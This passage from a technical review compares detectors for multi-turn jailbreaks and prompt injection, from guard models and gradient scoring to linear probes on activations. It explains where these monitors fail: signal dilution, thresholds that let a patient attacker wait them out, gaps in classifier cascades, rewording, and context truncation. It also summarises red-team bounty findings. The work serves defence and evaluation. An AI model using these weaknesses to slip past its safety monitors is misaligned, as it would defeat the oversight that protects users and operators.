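Compression lowered recall in eight of the nine combinations. The exception is Qwen3Guard with the hyphenated list, and replacing the hyphens with numbers cut its recall from 93.8% to 33.6%. The user's words are the same in both lists, so the result depends on something other than how much of the attack survives compression. The runs that produced the 93.8% also used different random seeds from all the others. Qwen3Guard's recall on full conversations was 54.9% in every run, while recall for every other combination varied. An independent repetition would be worthwhile before anyone relies on this result.

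High recall also means little without a false-positive rate, and Kim reports false positives only for Llama Guard, on a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. On that set, the hyphenated list gave 98.0% recall and a 1.1% false-positive rate, or one false alarm. Qwen3Guard, which had the best compressed result, has no published false-positive rate in this setting.

Dropping the assistant's replies shortens the input but also removes evidence. In the heating example, a list of eight identical requests doesn't show whether the assistant raised the temperature eight times or refused every time. Kim acknowledges that the method may miss signs that the model has begun to comply, and did not test it against attackers who know about the compression.

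### Costs side by side

The next table assumes 20 user messages of equal length, with a check after each one and no caching of the language model's intermediate results. For the hierarchical detector, it also assumes that the operator stores the encodings.

| Design | Stored between checks | Processed at each check | Messages read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | Full text | Everything so far | 210 |
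| Recurrent state | 6,144 numbers | New message and state | 20 |
| Hierarchical attention | About 197,000 numbers per message | New message, then all stored encodings | 20 |
| Compressed list | User messages | All user messages so far | 210 |

The totals for re-reading and the compressed list are equal because the count leaves out replies. Chen and colleagues' monitors don't read replies either, so compression would save them almost nothing. Compression helps detectors that would otherwise read both sides of the conversation.

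The totals also count every reading equally, but a guard model with eight billion parameters does far more computation per token than a BERT encoder. In the DeepContext test, the difference in model size probably mattered more than conversation length, because the larger guard models read at most five turns at a time.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

A re-reading monitor has the highest recall in the following table, but the false-positive rates and test sets differ too much to conclude that it works best.

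| Detector | Attacks tested | Harmless conversations tested | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading with the plainest prompt, in the retest by Pramod and colleagues | 1,059 | 525 | 94.4% | At most 10% |
| DeepContext | 210 | 800 | 83% | About 3.5% |
| Hierarchical detector of Hu and colleagues | 5,856 | 8,182 | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3Guard with hyphens, trained by Kim | 2,037 | None reported | 93.8% | Not reported |

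F1 scores are also hard to compare, because precision depends on how common attacks are in the test set. Attacks made up 21% of the conversations in DeepContext's test set and 42% in the hierarchical detector's. If DeepContext kept the same recall and false-positive rate on a test set with 42% attacks, its F1 would rise from 0.84 to 0.88, closing almost half the gap between the two detectors.

The difficulty of the attacks matters even more. Llama Guard with hyphens had a recall of 98.0% on Kim's smaller test set and 24.1% on SafeDialBench. A ten-point lead on one test set is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

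Commercial interest is another reason for caution. DeepContext was written by researchers at Highflame and the hierarchical detector paper by researchers at Zscaler, and both companies sell AI security products. Kim works at KAIST, a Korean university, and Pramod and colleagues at Oxford. In both company papers, the company's own detector ranks first. The measurements may still be right, but each team chose the rival products, settings and test data. The public sources that Albrethsen and colleagues list account for only 39% of their training data, and the full set is private, so outsiders can't check how closely it resembles the test data.

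None of the three trained detectors has been tested on a type of attack deliberately left out of its training. Kim's test comes closest, because its training and test attacks come from different collections. Recall in that test ranged from 17% to 94%. A third of the attacks in DeepContext's test come from two sources that also supplied training data, although the individual conversations are different. Chen and colleagues' prompts, which were not written for prompt injection, did little better than chance when Pramod and colleagues applied them to it.

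A fair comparison would train every design on the same conversations, match the lengths of attacks and harmless chats, hold one type of attack out of training, and report recall at the same false-positive rate. The existing datasets make this difficult. SafeDialBench is Kim's main test set and supplies 408 of the attacks in the hierarchical detector's test, but it is also part of DeepContext's training data, so testing all three detectors on it would give DeepContext an unfair advantage.

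## Does reading more of the conversation always improve detection?

Reading more of a conversation can make detection worse. Earlier turns help if they contain evidence and the detector can connect it with the latest turn. Otherwise they can obscure a harmful request or cause a false alarm. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions on how much a detector should read, probably because they tested different kinds of detectors on different kinds of attacks.

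### How GradSafe scores a prompt

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested window size more directly, using GradSafe, a detector that Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) designed for single prompts.

GradSafe works from a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It supposes that the model answers a prompt with "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would make that answer more or less likely. Xie and colleagues observed that harmful prompts produce similar gradients on certain parameters, while harmless prompts produce different ones. The method has four steps:

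1. Calculate the gradients for two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, and divide them into slices. For a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, there are about 2.5 million slices.
2. Average the two harmful gradients in each slice to get a reference direction.
3. Keep only the slices that clearly separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, about 200,000 in this case.
4. For a new prompt, measure how closely its gradient matches the reference direction in each of these slices, and average the results.

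The last step measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With no further training, GradSafe had an F1 of 0.71 on one set of prompts and 0.90 on another. The original Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this kind of task, had 0.52 and 0.82.

### One turn or the whole history?

To apply GradSafe to conversations, the 2026 study joined only the user turns in each window into one text, scored each text, and kept the highest score. A separate full-history version joined all the user turns and scored them once.

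The attacks included 537 conversations written by people and 149 successful Crescendo conversations, which a language model generated against Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless set was 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, sampled to match the lengths of the human-written attacks. The table gives the AUC for each window size.

| User turns scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B |
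|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 | 0.301 |
| All, scored once | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 |

On Llama, longer windows were worse at detecting the human-written attacks. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless conversations, recall was 51% for single turns, 40% for three turns and 32% for the full history. Single turns also did best for each of the six attack tactics with enough examples to compare.

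The Qwen results are weak evidence that more context helps. The AUC hardly changed between one turn and seven. It was highest with the full history, but that version also dropped the maximum rule, and the change of rule may explain the rise. At a 10% false-positive rate, scoring the full history caught 9.7% of attacks, no better than flagging conversations at random, while scoring single turns caught 14.5%.

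The Crescendo results are worse than chance for every setting except single turns, so the harmless conversations usually scored higher than the attacks. Conversation length may explain part of this. The Crescendo attacks averaged about three user turns, while 1,260 of the 2,000 harmless conversations had at least four and therefore more chances of a high score. If single-turn scores were pure noise, a three-turn attack would have a higher maximum than a six-turn harmless conversation only a third of the time. But length can't explain all of it, because the full-history version takes no maximum and its AUC was only 0.316.

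The researchers attribute this to Crescendo's neutral, formal user turns and to the harmful content usually appearing in the replies, which GradSafe didn't read. Llama Guard 3 had the same difficulty when it read only the user's turns. Its AUC was 0.139 for single turns and 0.194 for the full history on Crescendo, and about 0.45 on the human-written attacks. Meta designed Llama Guard to judge both prompts and replies against a list of harm categories, so this test doesn't show how well it works in normal use.

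### Does harmless text dilute the signal?

The researchers attribute the decline on Llama to dilution, in which a harmful signal weakens when a detector scores it together with a lot of harmless text. Suppose the harmful turn's gradient points exactly along the reference direction, so its score is 1. Each harmless turn adds a gradient of the same size, at right angles to the reference and to all the others. A window with one harmful turn and h harmless ones then scores 1/√(1 + h), which is 0.71 with one harmless turn, 0.58 with two and 0.38 with six. Real gradients don't simply add up when turns are joined, but the example shows how harmless text can lower a score without changing the harmful request.

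The results on long conversations fit this explanation. Across all the human-written attacks, detection on single turns had an AUC 0.07 higher than detection on the full history. The difference was 0.12 for conversations with at least seven user turns, which have more text to dilute the signal.

*LongGuard* (2026) provides better evidence because it separates dilution from length. It tested guard models on unsafe text in inputs of different lengths. When harmless filler made up the extra length, recall fell from 76.0% at about 250 words to 25.1% at about 32,000. When the unsafe text was repeated instead, recall fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length alone therefore reduced recall, but the decline was almost three times as large when the share of unsafe text also shrank. Repetition gives the model more chances to notice the unsafe text, so the experiment can't measure the two effects exactly.

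The Qwen results are evidence against dilution as a general explanation, since performance didn't steadily decline as the window grew. However, GradSafe found so little signal on Qwen that there was not much to dilute. The Llama results are stronger evidence against dilution. If the surrounding context only added noise, subtracting its effect should have improved detection. The researchers tried three ways of subtracting it, and all of them reduced the AUC, from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. They concluded that the subtraction also removed some of the harmful signal.

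Dilution also depends on how a detector combines its scores. Suppose ten consecutive tokens score 1 and the other 990 tokens in a text score 0. The average over the whole text is 0.01, but the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 1. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used this kind of maximum, among other designs, in small classifiers. Replacing averages with maximums made them more accurate on long inputs. The classifiers could still read the entire input, so avoiding dilution doesn't always require a shorter window.

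The GradSafe study therefore tests one way of scoring text, not session memory. Its reference direction comes from single prompts, and the method wasn't designed to connect a request with an earlier one. The study didn't test a detector that updates a state or adds up evidence from turn to turn. Hu and colleagues trained a hierarchical detector to compare turns, and it caught more attacks that way than when it averaged them.

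### Harmless test conversations can be too easy

The choice of harmless conversations affected the results more than the window size did. The researchers also tested GradSafe with 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, mostly two turns long and about topics such as cooking and travel. With a three-turn window, the AUC was 0.984, compared with 0.761 on WildChat. The threshold that gave the best F1 on the synthetic set flagged 8.7% of the harmless conversations in that set, but 90.9% of the WildChat conversations.

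Real conversations are harder because they include role play, technical instructions and sensitive subjects. They were also longer, so the maximum rule took the highest score from more windows. Choosing the threshold by F1 also favored a low setting, because attacks made up 75% of the synthetic test and false alarms barely affect precision when attacks are that common.

The researchers left some jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample because real traffic contains them too, so some of the supposed false alarms were probably justified. This can't explain the result, though, because even if 200 of the 2,000 conversations were attacks and the detector flagged every one, it would still have flagged about 90% of the rest.

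An operator should therefore set the threshold on harmless conversations from the service the detector will protect, and set it again after changing the model. When the researchers applied the threshold from Llama to Qwen, the detector flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on the window.

### Detecting an attack at the right time

Earlier turns are more useful for detecting decomposition attacks, because each sub-request is harmless alone. Pramod and colleagues tested how much the history helps against these attacks and whether the first alarm comes at a useful time.

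They measured timing with a "harm window", which is a span of messages rather than a length of text that a detector reads. It starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 14 is early because the unsent draft has not harmed anyone, and an alarm at message 71 is too late. The median harm window for decomposition was ten messages.

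The researchers compared three monitors that used the same language model, Gemma 4, with different prompts. The first saw only the agent's current message and judged the action in it. The second read the whole conversation after every message and judged the overall intent. The third also read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's current action. The next table gives recall and timing at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

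| Monitor | AUC | Recall | First alarm in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action, no history | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Overall intent, full history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Current action, full history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |

The history clearly helped the monitors detect attacks. All nine models that ran both of the first two monitors had a higher AUC with the full history, by 0.033 to 0.089. The drop in correctly timed alarms from 33.4% to 16.6% is harder to interpret, because the second monitor answered a different question and scored more messages. It often flagged the user's request, which came one message before the agent committed to the harmful action. Counting only its scores for the agent's messages raised correctly timed alarms to 41.0%.

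Comparing the two monitors that judge the current action isolates the effect of the history better. With the history, AUC, recall and timing all improved. But the timing figures use whichever permitted threshold worked best for each monitor on the test conversations. When the researchers set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless conversations, adding the history lowered correctly timed alarms from 33.4% to 21.4%. On another model, Qwen3.6, it raised them from 36.4% to 39.5%. The history therefore made detection more likely but did not reliably improve the timing.

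Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 came during preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message. Many operators would welcome an alarm at that point. These alarms also don't add to the false-positive rate, since the conversations were attacks.

Early alarms are a problem when the agent would have refused anyway. The researchers copied the attacks and changed the copies so that the agent refused instead of taking the first harmful action. The monitor without history flagged 28% of these copies. With the history, the action monitor flagged 47% and the intent monitor 95%. The user had made suspicious requests, so an operator might want to know about them. But blocking these conversations would have prevented no harm, and each alarm would take up reviewers' time.

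### The same history, a different question

On prompt injection, what the monitor was asked to judge made much more difference than how much context it had. With the full conversation, the monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of 0.521, barely above chance, while the one that judged the current action had an AUC of 0.985. Without the history, judging the current action still gave 0.921.

The harmless cases in this test also contained a malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it. A monitor that checks for malicious intent anywhere in the conversation will find it in both groups. The intent monitor gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless cases, so no threshold could keep false positives below 10%. The action monitor could distinguish an agent that obeyed the instruction from one that ignored it.

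Another monitor had the model read the full history and select at least five possibly suspicious quotations, then judge only those quotations and the user's first message. Its AUC was 0.953 on decomposition and 0.990 on injection. Its first alarm fell in the harm window in 49.5% of decomposition attacks, or 37.8% with a threshold set beforehand, more than any of the three monitors in the table on the same model. Selecting evidence before judging it may reduce dilution while still drawing on the whole session, but each check takes two model calls.

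These results come from synthetic conversations. In the decomposition cases, Gemma could see the attacker's goal while it wrote the agent's side. Gemma also completed the injection cases, which began with recordings of other agents. To test whether seeing the goal had left clues in the text, the researchers regenerated 50 attacks without showing Gemma the goal. The intent monitor flagged 40 of the new versions, compared with 42 of the originals, so any such clues probably had little effect on detection.

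A model, Claude Opus 5, also judged where the harm window starts in decomposition attacks. A second model chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 conversations, so small differences in timing between monitors mean little. The harmless conversations were synthetic too, and the GradSafe results show how badly a threshold set on such data can fail on real traffic. At a stricter limit of 2% false positives, five of the six combinations of the three Gemma monitors and two threats had no usable threshold.

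The two studies are compatible. Many of the human-written attacks contained at least one turn that GradSafe could detect without the others, so adding more turns mostly diluted the signal. In the decomposition attacks, the evidence was spread over several requests, and the monitors were language models that could connect those requests.

### False alarms over a long session

Scoring short windows and taking the highest score avoids dilution, but false alarms then add up over a session as they do over a long document. With n independent windows and a false-alarm probability p in each, the detector flags a harmless session with probability

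1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and 500 windows, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The next table also gives the rate per window that would keep false alarms to 1% of sessions.

| Independent windows | Harmless sessions flagged at 0.1% per window | Rate per window needed for 1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.002% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.0005% |

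If a harmless passage causes a false alarm in one window, it will often cause another in the next, because overlapping windows share much of their text. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and fewer sessions have any than if the windows were independent.

For example, 500 windows of 512 tokens with a stride of 256 cover about 128,000 tokens. Taking every second window gives 250 that don't overlap. If these are independent, they alone flag 22% of harmless sessions. The other 250 can only raise this rate, but by less than independent windows would, so the total is between 22% and 39%. The overlap that protects against split phrases therefore also raises the false-alarm rate for the same text, though by less than the number of windows suggests.

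Windows that share no text can also be related, because they come from the same user. A nurse who asks about drug doses all day may trigger the detector repeatedly, while most users never do. When false alarms are concentrated in this way, a smaller share of sessions has one, but the same people will keep facing them.

A detector that rereads the full history has a similar problem if it makes a new decision after every turn. Its successive scores are closely related, but a long session still gives them more chances to cross the threshold.

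To keep the false-positive rate per session constant, the threshold has to rise with the number of windows, which makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, and one attack window scores on average three standard deviations above the harmless mean, with the same spread. For a session with one window, a 1% false-positive rate needs a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the harmless mean, which catches the attack 75% of the time. For 500 independent windows, the threshold rises to 4.1, which catches the same attack only 13% of the time.

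*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* recommends thresholds that depend on the conversation's length, but in a live session the operator doesn't know the final length and can't undo an earlier block. One solution is to allow a false-alarm probability of 0.5% over the first 100 windows, 0.25% over the next 100, and half the previous amount for each further 100. The total can't exceed 1%, however long the session lasts. But the threshold keeps rising, so an attacker can evade detection more easily by waiting.

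The operator could instead keep the threshold constant and accept more false alarms in long sessions. That is easier to justify if an alarm leads to a second check rather than an immediate block.

The operator needs enough real conversations of each length to measure the error rate. The WildChat sample contained 580 long conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only about six would trigger an alarm, too few to set a threshold accurately.

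## What changes when the detector also reads the model's replies and internal activations?

A detector that also reads the model's replies can catch requests that become recognisable as adversarial only once the model starts to answer them. If it reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, it can use information from the whole conversation without rereading it. But the activations have to contain the evidence in a form the detector can use, and they contain nothing from text that has left the model's context.

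A filter that reads only user text can miss a request when it fails to connect parts that the model connects. The model's reply then shows what the request was. In Crescendo conversations, too, the harmful content usually appears in the replies. But a detector that reads only replies lacks context. For example, it can't judge "Yes, but only the second one," which could answer almost any question.

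### Judging a reply beside its prompt

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, language models that it trains on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. The version published in 2025 used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read only the reply.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses in this arrangement. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering its parts through a longer text and having the model reassemble them. They could also get the answer past the output classifier by having the model word it so that its meaning was hard to recognise without the prompt.

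Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragmentation with disguised replies. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a version that reduces the model's capability less.

An exchange classifier evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. Caching means it doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

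The researchers paid outside red-teamers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

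The discovery rate fell by slightly more than half, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally robust and the discoveries were independent, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time.

The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But the exchange classifier is also a larger model than the old output classifier, which is why it needs about 50% more compute than the old system. Some of the improvement may come from its size rather than from reading the prompt and reply together.

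### Screening all traffic cheaply

To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade: a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier's threshold can be low because a flag leads only to a second check. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. If the larger classifier uses one unit per exchange, 100 exchanges take about 33 units for screening and 10 for second checks, so screening accounts for about 77% of the total.

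In the final system, a linear probe on the protected model's activations screens the traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Real traffic flagged |
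|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Its advantage in robustness is much less certain, because its discovery rate is estimated from a single discovery. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 queries, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems.

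No red-teamer found an attack on the final system that got all eight questions answered at half the usual detail. Nobody in the bounty program had found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Like all cascades, the final system also has the weakness that its second classifier never checks an attack the probe fails to flag.

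### How the linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, often several thousand, which are the token's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. A score of zero means a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, and a higher score means a higher probability. Anthropic's probe uses the activations from all layers at once.

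The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

The score of a single token can be high by chance, so the researchers trained the probe on the average over M consecutive tokens:

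z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

With M = 16, suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −1. The average is −7/16 ≈ −0.44, so a detector with a threshold of zero does not trigger. If all 16 tokens score 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the detector triggers. On live traffic, an exponentially weighted average replaces the plain average because it requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

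Training is also difficult because the label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probability at those words towards 50%, although the words are harmless. The researchers therefore weighted each position's training error in proportion to e^(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the score at position t. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still incurs a large penalty.

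They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work wasn't in the training data. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither averaging nor weighting, less often when it had one of them, and least often when it had both. Performance improved as M rose to about 16, then declined, presumably because longer averages dilute short harmful passages. Using fewer layers also made the probe worse.

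With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. When every detector was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as its large one. It also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining their scores helped. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, so the model may have written something harmful before then. The researchers also cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, far less than many models accept.

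### A short window with a long reach

Averaging the scores of 16 tokens resembles a sliding window, but each score can depend on the whole conversation, because the model can draw on every earlier token in its context when it computes a token's activations. A short window over activations can therefore contain information from earlier text that a short window over the input would leave out.

A detector that reads four tokens of text at a time must give xxxB the same score in both of the earlier streams, the forbidden xxxAxxxxBxxx and the harmless xxxxxxxxBxxx. The activations at B can differ, because the model has already read A in the forbidden stream. A probe that reads only the activations at B could therefore separate the two streams, so the proofs about input windows don't apply to detectors that read activations.

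The probe is a session detector by the definition used so far, as long as the session stays in the model's context. Its memory is the record of earlier tokens that the model keeps to write its reply.

However, the activations may not differ in a way the probe can use. The model may not have connected A with B, or may have connected them in a form a linear probe can't read. Suppose one activation is 1 if "copper" has appeared and 0 if not, and another does the same for "kettle". A probe can detect the two words together by adding the activations and subtracting 1.5, which gives a positive score only when both are 1.

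No linear probe can use the same two activations to detect that exactly one of the words has appeared. Suppose the probe has weights p and q and constant b. It must give a positive score when either word appears alone, so p + b > 0 and q + b > 0, and adding these gives p + q + 2b > 0. It must give a score of zero or less when neither word or both words have appeared, so b ≤ 0 and p + q + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives p + q + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. The two activations contain the information, but detecting it requires a nonlinear classifier or another activation that already combines them.

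Probes have an advantage when the model acts on a request. If the model uses the combination of A and B to write its reply, that combination must affect the activations somewhere. But the model is less likely to preserve a fact it doesn't need. In the heating example, the assistant can grant each request for one more degree without keeping a count, so the activations may not contain a total for a probe to read.

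### Guards that score every token

A separate guard model can keep the earlier text in its own activations, without access to the protected model's activations. Alibaba's Qwen team built one called Qwen3Guard-Stream (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). One classifier scores the user's prompt at its last token, and another scores each token of the reply as it arrives. To prevent false alarms from single tokens, the guard flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens score as unsafe or controversial.

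This version of Qwen3Guard reads each token once, and in the team's tests its processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the reply. Processing time grew much faster for another version, which reread the whole reply after every 32 new tokens.

The streaming guard is slightly less accurate because it has to judge replies before they are complete. On English replies, its largest version averaged an F1 of 81.1 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete replies. Both averages are somewhat inflated because the team used whichever of two strictness settings did better on each test set.

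The Qwen team also had to train its guard to find where the harm begins, but used a different method from Anthropic's weighting. The team had several language models continue each unsafe reply from many points. It labeled a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the continuations from there were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. The second condition was necessary because a model can continue harmless text in a harmful way. People marked where the harm began in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time.

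Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *PGuard* whether giving a detector its own memory improves detection when the activations it reads already depend on earlier text. Their guard, also from Alibaba, reads activations from three layers of the protected model. One version classifies each token separately. Another keeps several running averages that fade at different rates. The third uses a GRU, like the one in DeepContext, to carry a recurrent state from each token of the reply to the next. The table gives average F1 scores on two protected models.

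| Memory added to the activations | Prompts, Qwen3-8B | Prompts, Qwen3.5-9B | Replies, Qwen3-8B | Replies, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Running averages | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.858 | 0.833 |
| Recurrent state | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.860 |

On prompts, added memory raised F1 by at most 0.014. The guard scores a prompt at its end, where the activations can already reflect all of it. On replies, the gain was between 0.030 and 0.065. Some of that gain may come from steadier scores rather than from remembering more. With running averages, about 93% of flagged replies had at least 50 consecutive high-scoring tokens, compared with 60% to 69% without added memory. Testing a version that averages the separate token scores, as Anthropic's probe does, would help show how much of the gain comes from smoothing.

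Adding memory didn't always help. On prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, the detector without memory did best on Qwen3.5-9B, with an F1 of 0.833, compared with 0.789 for the version with a recurrent state and 0.773 for the version with running averages.

On replies, PGuard's best average was 0.860, compared with 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream in the same tests. On prompts, the two were nearly equal. Running PGuard slowed the protected model's output by less than 3%. Both sets of results come from the developers, and Lin and colleagues used fixed test sets and did not test attackers who adapt over several turns. They acknowledge that an attack may succeed without leaving a clear signal in the activations, and suggest studying role play and fiction as possible cases.

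### Finding a short request in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several ways of combining token scores on much longer inputs. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor only the input, so the experiments measure the benefit of reading activations but not replies.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on very long inputs, made by adding large amounts of code to short requests. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

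The selected design calculates an average over every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. The average is

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where both sums cover the ten tokens ending at t, v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a weight computed from that token's activations. The weights let relevant tokens count for more. The probe has ten sets of learned weights and scores, known as attention heads.

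| How the detector combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Same, but trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Highest exponentially weighted average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
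| Highest single-token scores | 0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Highest ten-token weighted average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt, no probe | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The second and fifth rows give the clearest evidence that a probe can miss a signal that is present. The researchers trained both probes with weighted averages, but tested the fifth using the highest single-token scores. Misses on long attacks fell from 87.9% to zero, so the activations must have contained a usable signal. But this design also flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs, because one high-scoring token among hundreds of thousands was enough to trigger it.

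The exponentially weighted average gave the newest token a weight of 0.5, so it smoothed independent noise only as much as a plain average of three tokens. That may explain why it raised more false alarms than the ten-token design. The results are consistent with Anthropic's finding that moderate averaging works best, although the best length probably depends on the model and the training data.

Training the weighted-average probe on long inputs solved the problem without a short window, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short inputs. The two successful designs therefore differ mainly in the resources they require. The researchers set every probe's threshold on short prompts, so the table doesn't compare the designs at equal false-positive rates.

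Long context was easier to handle than gradual escalation. The selected probe still missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation begins harmlessly and becomes explicitly malicious, even though the activations could reflect every earlier turn and the training data included conversations of this kind. The prompted Gemini model missed half as many but flagged more of the harmless conversations. The test set apparently had only 61 harmless conversations, since every false-positive rate reported for them is a multiple of 1/61, so the selected probe's 11.5% represents seven false alarms.

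The probes were also vulnerable to rewording. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks in their original form and 42.5% after another model rewrote them to make them harder to recognise. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Text the model no longer has

Activations can reflect only text that is in the model's context. When a conversation grows too long, an application may cut off the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. Suppose two conversations differ only in the first message, where one has "copper" and the other "pan". If the application deletes that message and the model processes the rest from scratch, the remaining text and the activations are identical, so every probe must give both conversations the same score. The limits on bounded windows therefore apply to the model's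 context too.

The model can't use the deleted word either, so this is often harmless. But the effects of an earlier request can outlast the text. If the assistant has already raised the heating by three degrees, the thermostat stays at the new setting after the application deletes the conversation. A request for one more degree then breaks the rule, but the detector can't tell that from the activations.

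A summary of the conversation preserves some of the evidence, but it is usually written for a purpose other than detection. It may record that the user wants a kettle repaired and omit the sequence of requests that made the conversation suspicious. The probe can then read only the activations the model produces when it processes the summary.

A detector's own state can still hold evidence from deleted turns if that state is kept between requests. PGuard's recurrent state takes less than two kilobytes, but its serving software keeps it only while the model handles one request. For the next request, PGuard computes a new state from whatever text the application sends. To preserve that evidence, the operator would have to save the old state and adapt the guard to use it.

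## What escapes even a complete record of the session?

A detector that records a whole session can still miss a task split across several sessions, because a session is itself a window over the user's activity. It can also miss an attack within a single session if recognising the attack takes more computing power than the detector has. More memory helps only with the first problem, and it creates risks for innocent users.

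### A session is a window too

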